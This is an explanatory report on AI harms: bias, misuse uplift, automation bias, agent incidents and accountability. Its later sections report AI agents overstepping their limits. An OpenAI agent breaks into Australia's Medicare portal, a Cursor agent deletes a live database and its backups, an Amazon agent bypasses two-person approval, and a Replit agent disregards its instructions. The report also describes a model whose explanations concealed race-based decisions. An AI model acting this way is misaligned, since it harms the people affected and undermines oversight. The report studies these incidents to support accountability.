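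A biased decision is harder to escape when many organizations use the same system. Like applicants to the three lenders that shared a model, a job applicant may face the same bias at every employer that uses the same software.

Opacity makes bias harder to notice. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reports that Northpointe did not disclose how it calculated COMPAS scores, so defendants could not see what caused the disparity in scores. Asking a language model to explain its decisions may not reveal the bias either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when only the candidate's apparent race or sex was changed. The model's written explanations gave ordinary professional reasons and never mentioned race or sex.

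### The case for using an algorithm

Human decisions are also biased and opaque, so removing an algorithm can make matters worse. Gao and colleagues found no significant gap by race or sex in their tests of GPT-5.4-mini, while employers in the field experiment favoured White applicants. If the model's result held for an employer's own vacancies, replacing a typical recruiter with such a model might well reduce discrimination.

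Algorithms are also easier to test for bias than people are. A researcher can show a model the same résumé thousands of times with different names, whereas a human recruiter would soon notice. To measure bias among human recruiters, researchers sent out about 83,000 fictitious applications in a field experiment, and even then they could learn little about any one recruiter.

Correcting an algorithm can also be easier than correcting people. Changing what the health-care algorithm predicted removed most of the measured bias at once, which would be hard to do by retraining thousands of doctors. Karvonen and Marks reduced hiring gaps to below 2.5 points by editing the models' internal activity. The edits lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by between 0.1 and 3.7 points, depending on the model.

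These advantages depend on someone having access to the system and testing it under realistic conditions. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, but an audit that uses only short, generic prompts could miss a serious problem. One model that Karvonen and Marks tested, Mistral Small 24B, had a racial gap of 2 points in the simple test and 11 points once they added a real company's details. An employer would have to audit the system with its own adverts, instructions and company information, and repeat the audit whenever it changed them or the vendor updated the model.

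## When does AI make harmful acts easier?

The barrier to a harmful act has five parts: skill, time, money, scale (how many targets one person can reach) and the risk of being caught. An AI system can lower some parts but not others. A chatbot that writes convincing letters saves a fraudster time and makes up for bad spelling, but the fraudster still needs a bank account to receive the money, and the police can still trace the payment.

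Lowering the cost of a harmful act can make it much more common, even if nothing else changes. Suppose that one attempted fraud in 100 succeeds and brings in $20,000, so the average attempt brings in $200. If each attempt takes $500 worth of a skilled person's time, the fraud loses money. If software can make the attempt for $50, the average profit is $150, and the fraudster has a reason to make thousands of attempts. Many more people will then lose money to the same kind of fraud.

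### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is how much an AI system adds to what a person could do by other means. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) defines it for beginners as performing better with a language model than with internet resources alone. Other studies could compare the model with existing software or human help, and the choice of comparison can greatly change the measured uplift.

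In an invented example, 2% of beginners complete a task with no help, 20% with a search engine, 25% with a chatbot and 40% with an experienced friend. The chatbot's uplift is 23 percentage points over no help but only 5 over the search engine, and the chatbot helps less than the friend does. An alarming answer from a chatbot is therefore weak evidence of added risk if a search engine finds the same answer in a minute. Hoffmann recommends that developers assess a model's marginal utility, meaning what it adds to existing ways of doing the task.

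The friend may be the wrong comparison for a criminal, though. A friend can refuse to help or go to the police, so somebody planning harm may have no friend to ask.

The baseline also changes as new models are released. A company deciding whether to release a model could compare it with the models anyone can already download. By that measure, each release might add only a little risk, even if a few years of releases add a lot. A comparison with what people could do before any of these models existed would measure the total increase, but it would be less useful for judging whether withholding the latest model would help.

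### Sexual images made without consent

The AI Incident Database contains dozens of cases of people using AI to make sexual images of a real person without consent. Hoffmann reports that the victims are overwhelmingly women and girls. Many of these cases involve "nudify" apps, which Hoffmann classifies as harm by design.

Image generators have existed since about 2017, but, according to Hoffmann, the incidents surged once nudify apps and pornographic video generators became widely available online. Before that, making a convincing fake took some skill with photographs or software, but the students in Almendralejo who made fake nudes of their classmates needed only an app and some ordinary pictures. An app also makes it almost as easy to target a whole class as one person.

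The timing suggests that easy access caused much of the increase, but it doesn't measure the uplift. The database relies on journalists, who may have covered these cases more as public concern grew. It also leaves out fakes made with ordinary photo-editing software, so it can't show how many of the new images replaced older kinds of fake. Replacement probably explains little of the surge, because teenagers who couldn't edit photographs had no way to make fakes before.

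Little can go wrong in making a fake nude, also, because the image only has to be good enough to humiliate someone. By contrast, someone attacking a company has to get past its defences, and someone working with biology has to make an experiment succeed.

### The rise in cyberattacks in autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), is about software that lets AI agents carry out much of an attack. The software's makers meant it for testing an organisation's own defences, but attackers now combine it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

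The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that attackers who use AI tools work faster and search more thoroughly than those who don't, at low cost and on a large scale (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). But it also found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

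The agency said the tools give the typical attacker no new capability, but also that they contribute to "an uplift in capability". Both statements can be true if the first is about which attacks are possible and the second is about how many people can carry them out, and how often. The hypothetical fraudster's software has the same effect.

Some evidence suggests that AI also lowers the skill barrier. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a law firm's summary of data from the AI company Anthropic, describes signs that AI meaningfully helps attackers who would previously have counted as unsophisticated. Anthropic can see only the misuse of its own models, so its data may not be a fair sample of attackers. In Johnson (2026), *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, an analyst at the security company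 CrowdStrike describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker gave an AI agent only rudimentary instructions, and within 90 minutes it had found and exploited a weakness. The attacker didn't need to know how to do this without AI, though they may have known.

The risk of detection may have risen, at least for now, because these agents generate a lot of suspicious activity, which makes them easy to notice. The NCSC warns that future tools could be stealthier. Detecting an attack also doesn't identify the attacker, so attackers may not be any more likely to be arrested.

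The size of the rise is hard to determine. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that AI was helping people discover far more software flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in attacks exploiting them. The two reports don't necessarily conflict, because the later announcement concerns attacks that used AI, mostly on flaws that organisations should already have fixed. Some of the increase could also come from investigators getting better at recognising AI tools.

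The NCSC had expected roughly this pattern. It wrote in *Impact of AI on cyber threat*, its assessment of the period to 2025, that AI lowers the barrier for novice criminals, hackers for hire and hacktivists. It next forecast that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks up to 2027 by improving existing techniques, without creating new kinds of threat (quoted in ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*).

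### A trial with 153 novices in biology

Researchers have measured uplift directly in biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They blocked AI tools for the second group, including the AI answers in search engines.

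Participants worked without human guidance for eight weeks in a real laboratory. Three of their five tasks formed a core set that modelled the main steps of producing a virus. Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the core set, and the difference was not significant.

With only nine successes, the trial could not rule out a sizeable effect either. The success rate with the models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with the models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with the models and 18.8% without them. At the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

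People with the models did better on some other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without the models, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with the models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

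The researchers afterwards pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is the best single estimate from the trial, but it deserves less weight than a planned analysis would.

The trial mainly tested skill and time. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, a stock of materials and hourly pay, so it didn't test whether AI would help someone get these things or avoid being caught. The models also ran without their safety classifiers, the filters meant to block dangerous requests, so those filters can't explain the weak results.

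### Why the trial doesn't settle what later models do

The trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate of the risk from leading models. Tests on a computer gave a very different result, which is one reason for caution. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of biology tasks. On three of the four sets with expert results, the novices with models also outperformed experts who had only the internet.

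The two studies are compatible because knowing what to do in a laboratory isn't the same as doing it. Many people attribute the gap to tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from experience. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube their most helpful resource, which fits this explanation because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

The models also frequently gave incorrect advice, according to the nonprofit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, which analysed the participants' conversations with the models (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so part of the barrier in 2025 was a fault that developers have since reduced.

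Better advice doesn't show how many novices would now complete the tasks. In the medical study by Bean and colleagues, members of the public often failed to use correct suggestions, and Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often did better than novices using them. So uplift could also grow as people get better at using the models. Measuring uplift would take another, preferably larger, laboratory trial with current models.

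Some biologists doubt that inexperience ever did much to prevent misuse. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest kinds of misuse would require only basic laboratory skills. Their combined laboratory experience of about 60 years makes their view worth taking seriously, but it is still a judgement and doesn't measure what AI adds.

Other recent assessments cover more than novices. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out by itself, using harmless organisms. If a model could run automated equipment, a user's lack of practical skill would matter less. But a simulation can't fully test this, because real samples get contaminated and machines break.

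Trained scientists may benefit too. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five concerning cases of scientists using its Claude chatbot for biology research (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Scientists already have many of the skills that the novices lacked, so AI might mainly save them time or fill gaps in an unfamiliar specialism. A trial with novices can't measure the size of that effect.

### Which parts of the barrier are lower?

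| Part of the barrier | Sexual images | Cyberattacks | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Much lower | Lower, at least for attacks on known weaknesses | Perhaps slightly lower with mid-2025 models; newer models give better advice |
| Time | Much lower | Lower | Lower for growing cells; no clear difference on other tasks |
| Money | Probably lower | Lower | Not tested |
| Scale | Greater reach | Greater reach | Not tested |
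| Risk of being caught | Unclear | Detection may be more likely for now | Not tested |

The entries for images are based mainly on what the apps do and when incidents surged, and those for cyberattacks are based mainly on what investigators observed. Only biology has a randomised trial, and its entries are modest partly because that evidence is stricter. An equally strict trial of cyberattacks might show either less or more uplift than investigators' reports suggest.

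### Does harm track capability?

In October 2025, Hoffmann concluded from reading cases that the risk of harm correlates only weakly with a model's capabilities, but did not calculate the correlation. Many incidents involved specialised systems, such as the Arkansas program that miscalculated hours of home care. Hoffmann argues that the way people design, test and deploy a system matters more, and that policies aimed only at powerful models would miss much of the harm.

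Some evidence from 2026 supports the claim. The CrowdStrike analyst reported that many attackers get good enough results from older, easily obtained models. The software that guides an agent and keeps track of its work can make up for some of the underlying model's weaknesses. The spread of sexual images also followed the availability of apps more closely than the invention of image generators.

By contrast, tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that newer AI models could break into a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two models in its title succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened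 cyber range* (2026). As recently as April, the milestone had been a model completing a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

AISI measured the models' ability rather than harm. It switched off their safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. AISI also did not measure uplift, meaning how much the models would help a human attacker. Still, one model never completed the attack and its successors always did, which is strong evidence that capability can matter. The NCSC responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

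Looking at different timescales can reconcile the two sets of evidence. In any given month, harm depends heavily on which models people can get cheaply and use freely. The most capable models tend to be more expensive and better guarded, or their developers haven't released them, and this alone would weaken the correlation. Over several years, though, abilities spread from the leading models to cheap ones, and older models are now enough for many attackers.

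Hoffmann's claim therefore still describes the incident record fairly well, and it will probably remain true of errors like those in Arkansas, which had little to do with how powerful the system was. It is a less reliable guide to future harm from acts that people currently lack the skill to commit. For those acts, waiting for incidents to show a clear correlation would mean waiting until capable models were already widespread.

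### The same abilities in defence

Defenders can use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. *When AI leaves the lab* reports that UK government departments used leading models to examine their own services and found 407 weaknesses, some critical. In the speech that Martin previewed on 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month.

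It isn't clear whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that AI may expose some organisations for a while, but that defenders will eventually use the same tools. The advantage would then depend on what people still do better than AI. David Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects attackers to benefit more in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

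Defenders also can't use AI in the same way as attackers, as the NCSC points out in *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026). One likely reason is that mistakes have worse consequences for defenders. An attacker whose agent fails can usually try again, while a defender whose agent makes a bad change could shut down a hospital's records. Even useful repairs can be disruptive. Johnson mentions outages in the United States that seem to have come partly from the rush to fix flaws found by AI.

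This kind of defence also depends on having something to repair, such as a company's software. A student has no comparable way to protect an ordinary photograph of her face from a nudify app.

### Blocking misuse without blocking legitimate use

Because attackers and defenders often ask for the same things, safeguards can obstruct both. Hoffmann discusses this as the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff". A model usually can't detect a user's intent, so a safeguard that stops it from writing fraudulent emails will probably block some honest ones. Restrictions on malicious code can likewise make a model worse at writing ordinary programs.

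The trade-off is worse when misuse is rare. Suppose a model receives 100,000 requests about computer security, of which 100 come from attackers. A filter that blocks 90% of the attackers' requests and 2% of the others stops 90 harmful requests and 1,998 legitimate ones. A stricter filter that blocks 99% of the attackers' requests and 10% of the others stops 99 harmful requests and 9,990 legitimate ones. The stricter filter therefore stops nine more harmful requests but blocks almost 8,000 more legitimate ones.

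That could be a good trade-off if one of the nine would have led to many deaths, but a very bad one if they would have produced only a few more spam emails. It also depends on uplift. If a blocked attacker can switch to an open model that is nearly as good, the filter prevents only the extra harm the attacker could have done with the better model. Legitimate users can switch as well, so a good substitute reduces both the filter's benefit and the burden it places on them.

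The trade-off is mild for nudify apps, which have very little legitimate use, and much harsher for general image generators.

Developers can also restrict who gets access to a capable system, so that a hospital's security team can use abilities that an anonymous customer can't. This avoids some of the errors of a filter based only on the question, but it requires checking users and excludes legitimate ones who can't prove who they are. It also works only while outsiders can't build an equivalent. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) examines this problem for specialised biology tools whose developers withhold some details to limit misuse. Withholding details gives less protection the more of the tool an AI agent can reconstruct from what is published.

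## How does accountability get lost when AI takes part in decisions?

It is clear who is responsible when somebody uses an app to make a fake nude, but less clear when AI takes part in an ordinary decision, such as refusing a loan or cancelling a visa, and the decision is wrong. Accountability can fail because nobody effectively checks the AI's output, nobody can explain or reverse the decision, or nobody faces consequences for the mistake.

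These losses can occur separately. Loan officers at one lender might accept all of the AI's recommendations without reading them, while the lender still corrects mistakes and compensates applicants who complain. Staff at another lender might read every file and still be unable to explain why its model gave an applicant such a low score. A court could order that lender to pay damages without learning the reason for the score.

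### The English test and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Hoffmann describes a case involving a test that immigrants to the UK could take to prove their competence in English. The testing organisation, ETS, used voice recognition software to catch people who sat the test for several candidates. When the software flagged a recording, two staff members had to agree before ETS declared the result invalid.

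Over three years, the software flagged 97% of recordings. Reviewers declared more than half of the flagged recordings invalid and the rest questionable. The British government then cancelled thousands of visas and began deporting people.

The 97% flag rate alone was a reason to stop. If 500 of 1,000 candidates had cheated and the software had flagged all 500, it would also have had to flag 470 of the 500 honest candidates, or 94%, to reach 970 flags. A flag would then have been almost worthless as evidence. The flags could have been mostly right only if most candidates had cheated.

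A reviewer listening to one recording at a time could easily miss this. Somebody had to look at the results as a set, and Hoffmann concludes that nobody did. Hoffmann also suspects anchoring bias, in which people start from the software's answer and don't move far from it. That is plausible, but it is unclear whether the reviewers had any training in comparing voices. Untrained listeners could have made many mistakes even without the software.

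Requiring two reviewers also gives less protection than it seems to, because reviewers swayed by the same flag will tend to make the same mistakes. ETS could have tested for this by mixing in recordings from candidates it knew to be honest, without telling reviewers which recordings the software had flagged.

### Doctors who can't afford to disagree

People can also follow a score they don't trust. NarxCare is a US tool that uses prescription records to score a patient's risk of misusing or overdosing on opioids. The company behind it says the score should inform a doctor's decision, not determine it.

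However, many states require doctors and pharmacists to consult the program before prescribing controlled drugs. In some states, law enforcement can get the data without a warrant and use it to prosecute doctors and patients. Hoffmann reports that doctors who fear losing their licences rely heavily on the scores and prescribe less, even to patients with a legitimate need. Some people with chronic pain or several severe illnesses struggle to get their medication.

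Suppose a doctor who overrides a high score has a 1 in 1,000 chance of facing an investigation that would cost the doctor $500,000. Each override then costs the doctor $500 on average. Refusing the prescription costs the doctor almost nothing but leaves the patient in pain. The doctor's expected costs are the same even if the doctor is certain that the score is wrong.

Training against automation bias would therefore do little here. Protecting doctors who record a medical reason for overriding the score would probably help more, although it could also shelter a few who prescribe recklessly. Some refusals may also have prevented overdoses, so the drop in prescriptions doesn't by itself measure the harm.

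### Drivers with their hands on the wheel

People using driver assistance have to watch a system that is right nearly all the time, which is hard to do for long. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) examines 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before impact.

The late handover was only part of the problem. In crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene ahead for an average of 8 seconds. In the 11 crashes with more detailed data, no driver took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact, although all 11 cars had detected hands on the wheel. Nine of these cars gave no warning about the driver's attention until the last minute before the crash, and four of those nine gave none during that use of Autopilot.

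Most of these drivers had passed the car's supervision check without supervising the car, because the sensor only detected hands on the wheel. Similarly, an office's approval log records clicks, which don't show whether anyone reviewed the decisions.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) extends the analysis to 956 crashes with alleged Autopilot use. Investigators could determine how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver in 109 frontal crashes, and in 59 of them it was at least five seconds. The regulator found that Tesla, unlike its competitors, let Autopilot operate in a wide range of conditions while doing little to keep drivers engaged. Autopilot also resisted manual steering and switched off its own steering when drivers corrected it, which could discourage them from taking part in the driving. In December 2023, Tesla recalled all models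 with Autopilot.

These figures show that a person can be formally in charge, have several seconds to act and still not provide a useful check. They come only from crashes, so they don't show how often drivers intervened in time.

### Twelve failures between people and agents

Agents make supervision harder because they can take many actions before anyone checks them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (November 2026) sorts 695 incidents from AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database into 12 failure modes. In the 453 low-autonomy incidents, a person took part in each contribution the system made. In the other 242, the system acted on its own between points of human involvement. An incident can fall under more than one mode, so the counts below add up to more than 695.

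| Stage | Failure mode | What goes wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | People don't know that they are dealing with AI, or in what role it acts | 63 | 25 |
| During interaction | Unclear provenance | People can't tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 184 | 40 |
| During interaction | Limited visibility | Users can't see what the agent has done, is doing or will do next | 19 | 19 |
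| During interaction | Insufficient control | Users can't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 45 | 36 |
| During interaction | Boundary violation | The agent goes beyond what the user thought they had delegated | 170 | 91 |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or people | 114 | 38 |
| When wrong | No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but too late to stop the action | 6 | 54 |
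| When wrong | Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop the agent or transfer control doesn't work | 25 | 17 |
| When wrong | No effective repair | The people affected can't undo the action or get a proper remedy | 22 | 20 |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioral drift | The agent gradually departs from its role or the user's wishes | 43 | 13 |
| Over time | Overextension of delegated authority | Permission given for one purpose spreads to others | 16 | 28 |
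| Over time | Unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency | Users come to depend on the agent for support, judgement or tasks | 49 | 5 |

All 12 modes occurred at both levels of autonomy, but in different forms. At low autonomy, an undetected failure might be an error in a document, such as the invented references in a report that Deloitte sold to the Australian government for A$440,000. At high autonomy, a coding agent from the company Lovable wrote an access check that let in the people it should have blocked. The same flaw affected more than 170 applications, one of which exposed 18,697 user records.

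Lack of time to intervene appears in 22% of the high-autonomy incidents and 1% of the others. This fits the idea that agents can finish an action before anyone reacts, but the counts don't measure how often this happens in actual use. Most of the high-autonomy cases are also more recent, so changes in products or press coverage could explain some of the difference.

The finding that every mode occurs at both levels also depends partly on the method. The researchers derived the modes from a collection of mostly low-autonomy incidents. They might have drawn the categories differently if most of the incidents had involved autonomous agents.

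### What a person can see, stop and undo

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* argues that the deployment set-up, as well as the model, determines what a person can do about a failure. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. If the same model had been unable to make purchases, it could only have returned a list.

How an AI system is set up affects what its user can see. Someone who asked Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop couldn't see which files it was removing until it had removed a folder with about 15 years of family photographs. A list of proposed deletions would have given the user a chance to object.

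An AI agent can act too quickly for anyone to stop it. A Cursor coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. The company had issued the agent's access token for managing domains, but the token also allowed deletions. No human supervisor could have reacted in time, but a token with narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion.

Whether anyone can undo an AI agent's action depends on what the action leaves intact, and sometimes on people who never used the agent. ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the change. That customer had no chance to approve, see or stop what the assistant did.

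Approval steps can help, but they can also fail. Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug and bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. The agent took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Written instructions are weaker still because an agent can disregard them, as the Replit agent did when it deleted a live database. Withholding a permission prevents an agent from using it, unless the agent finds a way to get it.

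The evidence for this argument comes from incidents, not from experiments that gave one model the same task under different set-ups. The paper proposes such experiments. They would help show whether people read a list of proposed deletions, though they aren't needed to show that an agent without a means of payment can't buy eggs. The outcome also depends on the model, since a better one might have asked before buying anything.

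### Responsibility gaps, many hands and moral crumple zones

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. People are normally responsible for a machine's behaviour because they can predict and control it. But a machine that keeps learning can act on rules that its maker didn't write and its operator can't foresee. Matthias concluded that if neither has enough control, it would be unjust to hold either responsible, so society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they cause.

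The political theorist Dennis Thompson used the term "problem of many hands" for cases in which so many people contribute to an outcome that none of them seems responsible for it. This can happen without a learning machine. In the English-test case, somebody supplied the software, ETS chose to use it, reviewers confirmed its flags, and officials acted on the list. Each could point to somebody else's part in the decision. The harm was predictable once 97% of recordings had been flagged, so this was not the kind of gap Matthias described.

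Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes cases where blame for an automated system's failure falls on a nearby person who barely controlled it. Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots in a confusing situation they had little practice handling.

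The person in a crumple zone may still have done something wrong. A driver who looks away from the road for 8 seconds is careless, even if the car's design encourages it. NHTSA similarly holds that a driver's misuse doesn't necessarily rule out a defect, particularly if the design makes that misuse foreseeable. Blaming only the driver would leave the same design in every other car.

### Can the law close the gap?

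Critics of Matthias reply that people create responsibility gaps by failing to assign responsibility. Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that human choices, not the complexity of the technology, determine whether a gap appears. A company may be unable to predict every output of a learning system, but it can decide whether to sell the system, where to use it and how much access to give it.

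The law already holds people liable for things they didn't control in detail. An employer can be liable for an employee's mistake, and a manufacturer for a defective product, even if it took reasonable care. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive extends this liability for defective products to software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 ruling by a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline tried to avoid responsibility simply by arguing that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's policy didn't allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument, held it responsible for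 all the information on its website, and awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

The tribunal didn't need to know why the chatbot had made the mistake. But this was an easy case, with one obvious deployer, a loss that money could make up for and a screenshot of the conversation. Someone whose visa is wrongly revoked needs the decision reversed, and may have no proof that the software was wrong. The EU directive wouldn't help them either, because it covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, not revoked visas or refused loans.

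Much of the disagreement comes from using "responsibility" to mean either deserving blame or having to compensate people and correct mistakes. Matthias is mostly right about blame, since a company can take every reasonable precaution and still be surprised. The critics are right about the duty to compensate and correct, because legislators can impose it without finding anyone blameworthy. That duty matters more for accountability, but legal liability can still fall on somebody with little control, and it can't make an unexplainable decision explainable.

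### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government website, which tested whether the law was ready for such a case. OpenAI had built the agent and was running it internally, so there was no chain of companies to blame. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent was researching medical spending without the safeguards that public models usually have. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

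The breach happened on 19 June, and OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after going back through billions of test and training runs. The company e-mailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after its staff knew about it. It sent the e-mail to an address for tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the e-mail was sent.

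OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also said no personal information was believed to have been involved, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). The direct harm was therefore small, but for almost three months nobody outside the company could investigate the incident or repair the weakness.

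It is unclear whether anyone committed a crime. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese gave no direct answer when asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it hadn't technically broken the law. Criminal offences often require that a person intended the act or knew about it, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI told the agent to break in. This is close to the situation that worried Matthias.

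Australia's planned response fits the critics' argument. The government intends to create an AI safety regulator that can penalise companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. Government agencies also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply if a company's model caused harm and the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to stop it. Prosecutors wouldn't have to prove anyone intended the harm. As Information Age describes it, the offence is aimed at developers, so it might not cover a deployer that gave somebody else's agent far too much access.

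The official inquiry, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. It also found that the government's procedures were designed for malicious attacks and weren't suited to recognising this kind of incident.

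### Evidence for review, appeal and logging

Human review has mixed results. The physicians who tested CORA rejected most of its wrong answers when no source supported them. This suggests that reviewers can catch errors if they have useful evidence and are free to disagree. But giving reviewers more information doesn't always help. Hoffmann cites research in which explanations of an AI system's output sometimes made cognitive biases worse. In other research, people who knew more about AI tended to distrust its recommendations too much, which made their decisions less accurate.

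The case for appeals rests mainly on incidents in which they exposed or corrected a problem. Hoffmann describes an incident in which an appeal reduced a defendant's sentence and a US judge then admitted that a COMPAS score had lengthened the original one. The fruitless complaints in Arkansas show that an appeal needs to reach someone with the authority to investigate and change the decision.

Even a few appeals can reveal a widespread fault. The invented lender wrongly refuses 600 people a day, so if only one in ten complained, it would receive 60 valid complaints a day. But a successful appeal also has to remove the consequences of the wrong decision. On TikTok, groups of users have reported posts by minority creators to get the posts taken down. Hoffmann notes that a creator's penalties grow with the number of times people flag their posts, even if a review finds that the posts broke no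 rules.

Logs let people find and explain a harmful action afterward, though they can't stop it by themselves. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach because it had kept records of its agents' runs, and car data showed investigators that Tesla drivers had their hands on the wheel but weren't reacting. Such records can have large gaps. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly received data from crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police.

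According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, two public incident databases, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, don't record an agent's level of autonomy, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether there was an approval step, or whether anyone could undo the result. Without those details, a reader often can't tell whether the person blamed for a failure could realistically have prevented it.

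## How is an incident assigned to a factor, and do classifiers agree?

Assigning an incident to a factor means deciding which features of an AI system, or of its use, contributed to the harm. Editors of incident databases and researchers have each described parts of the method, which fit together as five steps:

1. Decide what the event is, and where it starts and ends.
2. Reconstruct the chain of harm.
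3. Separate what the sources establish from what the classifier infers.
4. Assign every factor that contributed, or choose one primary factor.
5. Record how confident the classifier is in each label, and why.

### Fixing the event and the evidence

An incident can be hard to define, even before anyone assigns it to a factor. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm became part of the process, and the harm continued long after the accusations, as many children went into foster care. An editor could also record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family.

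The choice affects the labels as well as the count. If the event includes the foster placements, the officials who made them are part of the chain of harm, and their decisions may add other factors. The AI Incident Database calls a repeated failure a "variant" if it has the same causes and AI system as a known incident and does similar harm.

According to Pittaras and McGregor, annotators using the Goals, Methods and Failures scheme mark the relevant passages in incident reports before they choose any label. This order makes it harder to pick a cause first and look for support afterward. Some facts will still be missing. Paeth and colleagues point out that even a developer may not have recorded what a system did, so mandatory reporting would reduce the uncertainty but not remove it.

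### The Replit deletion

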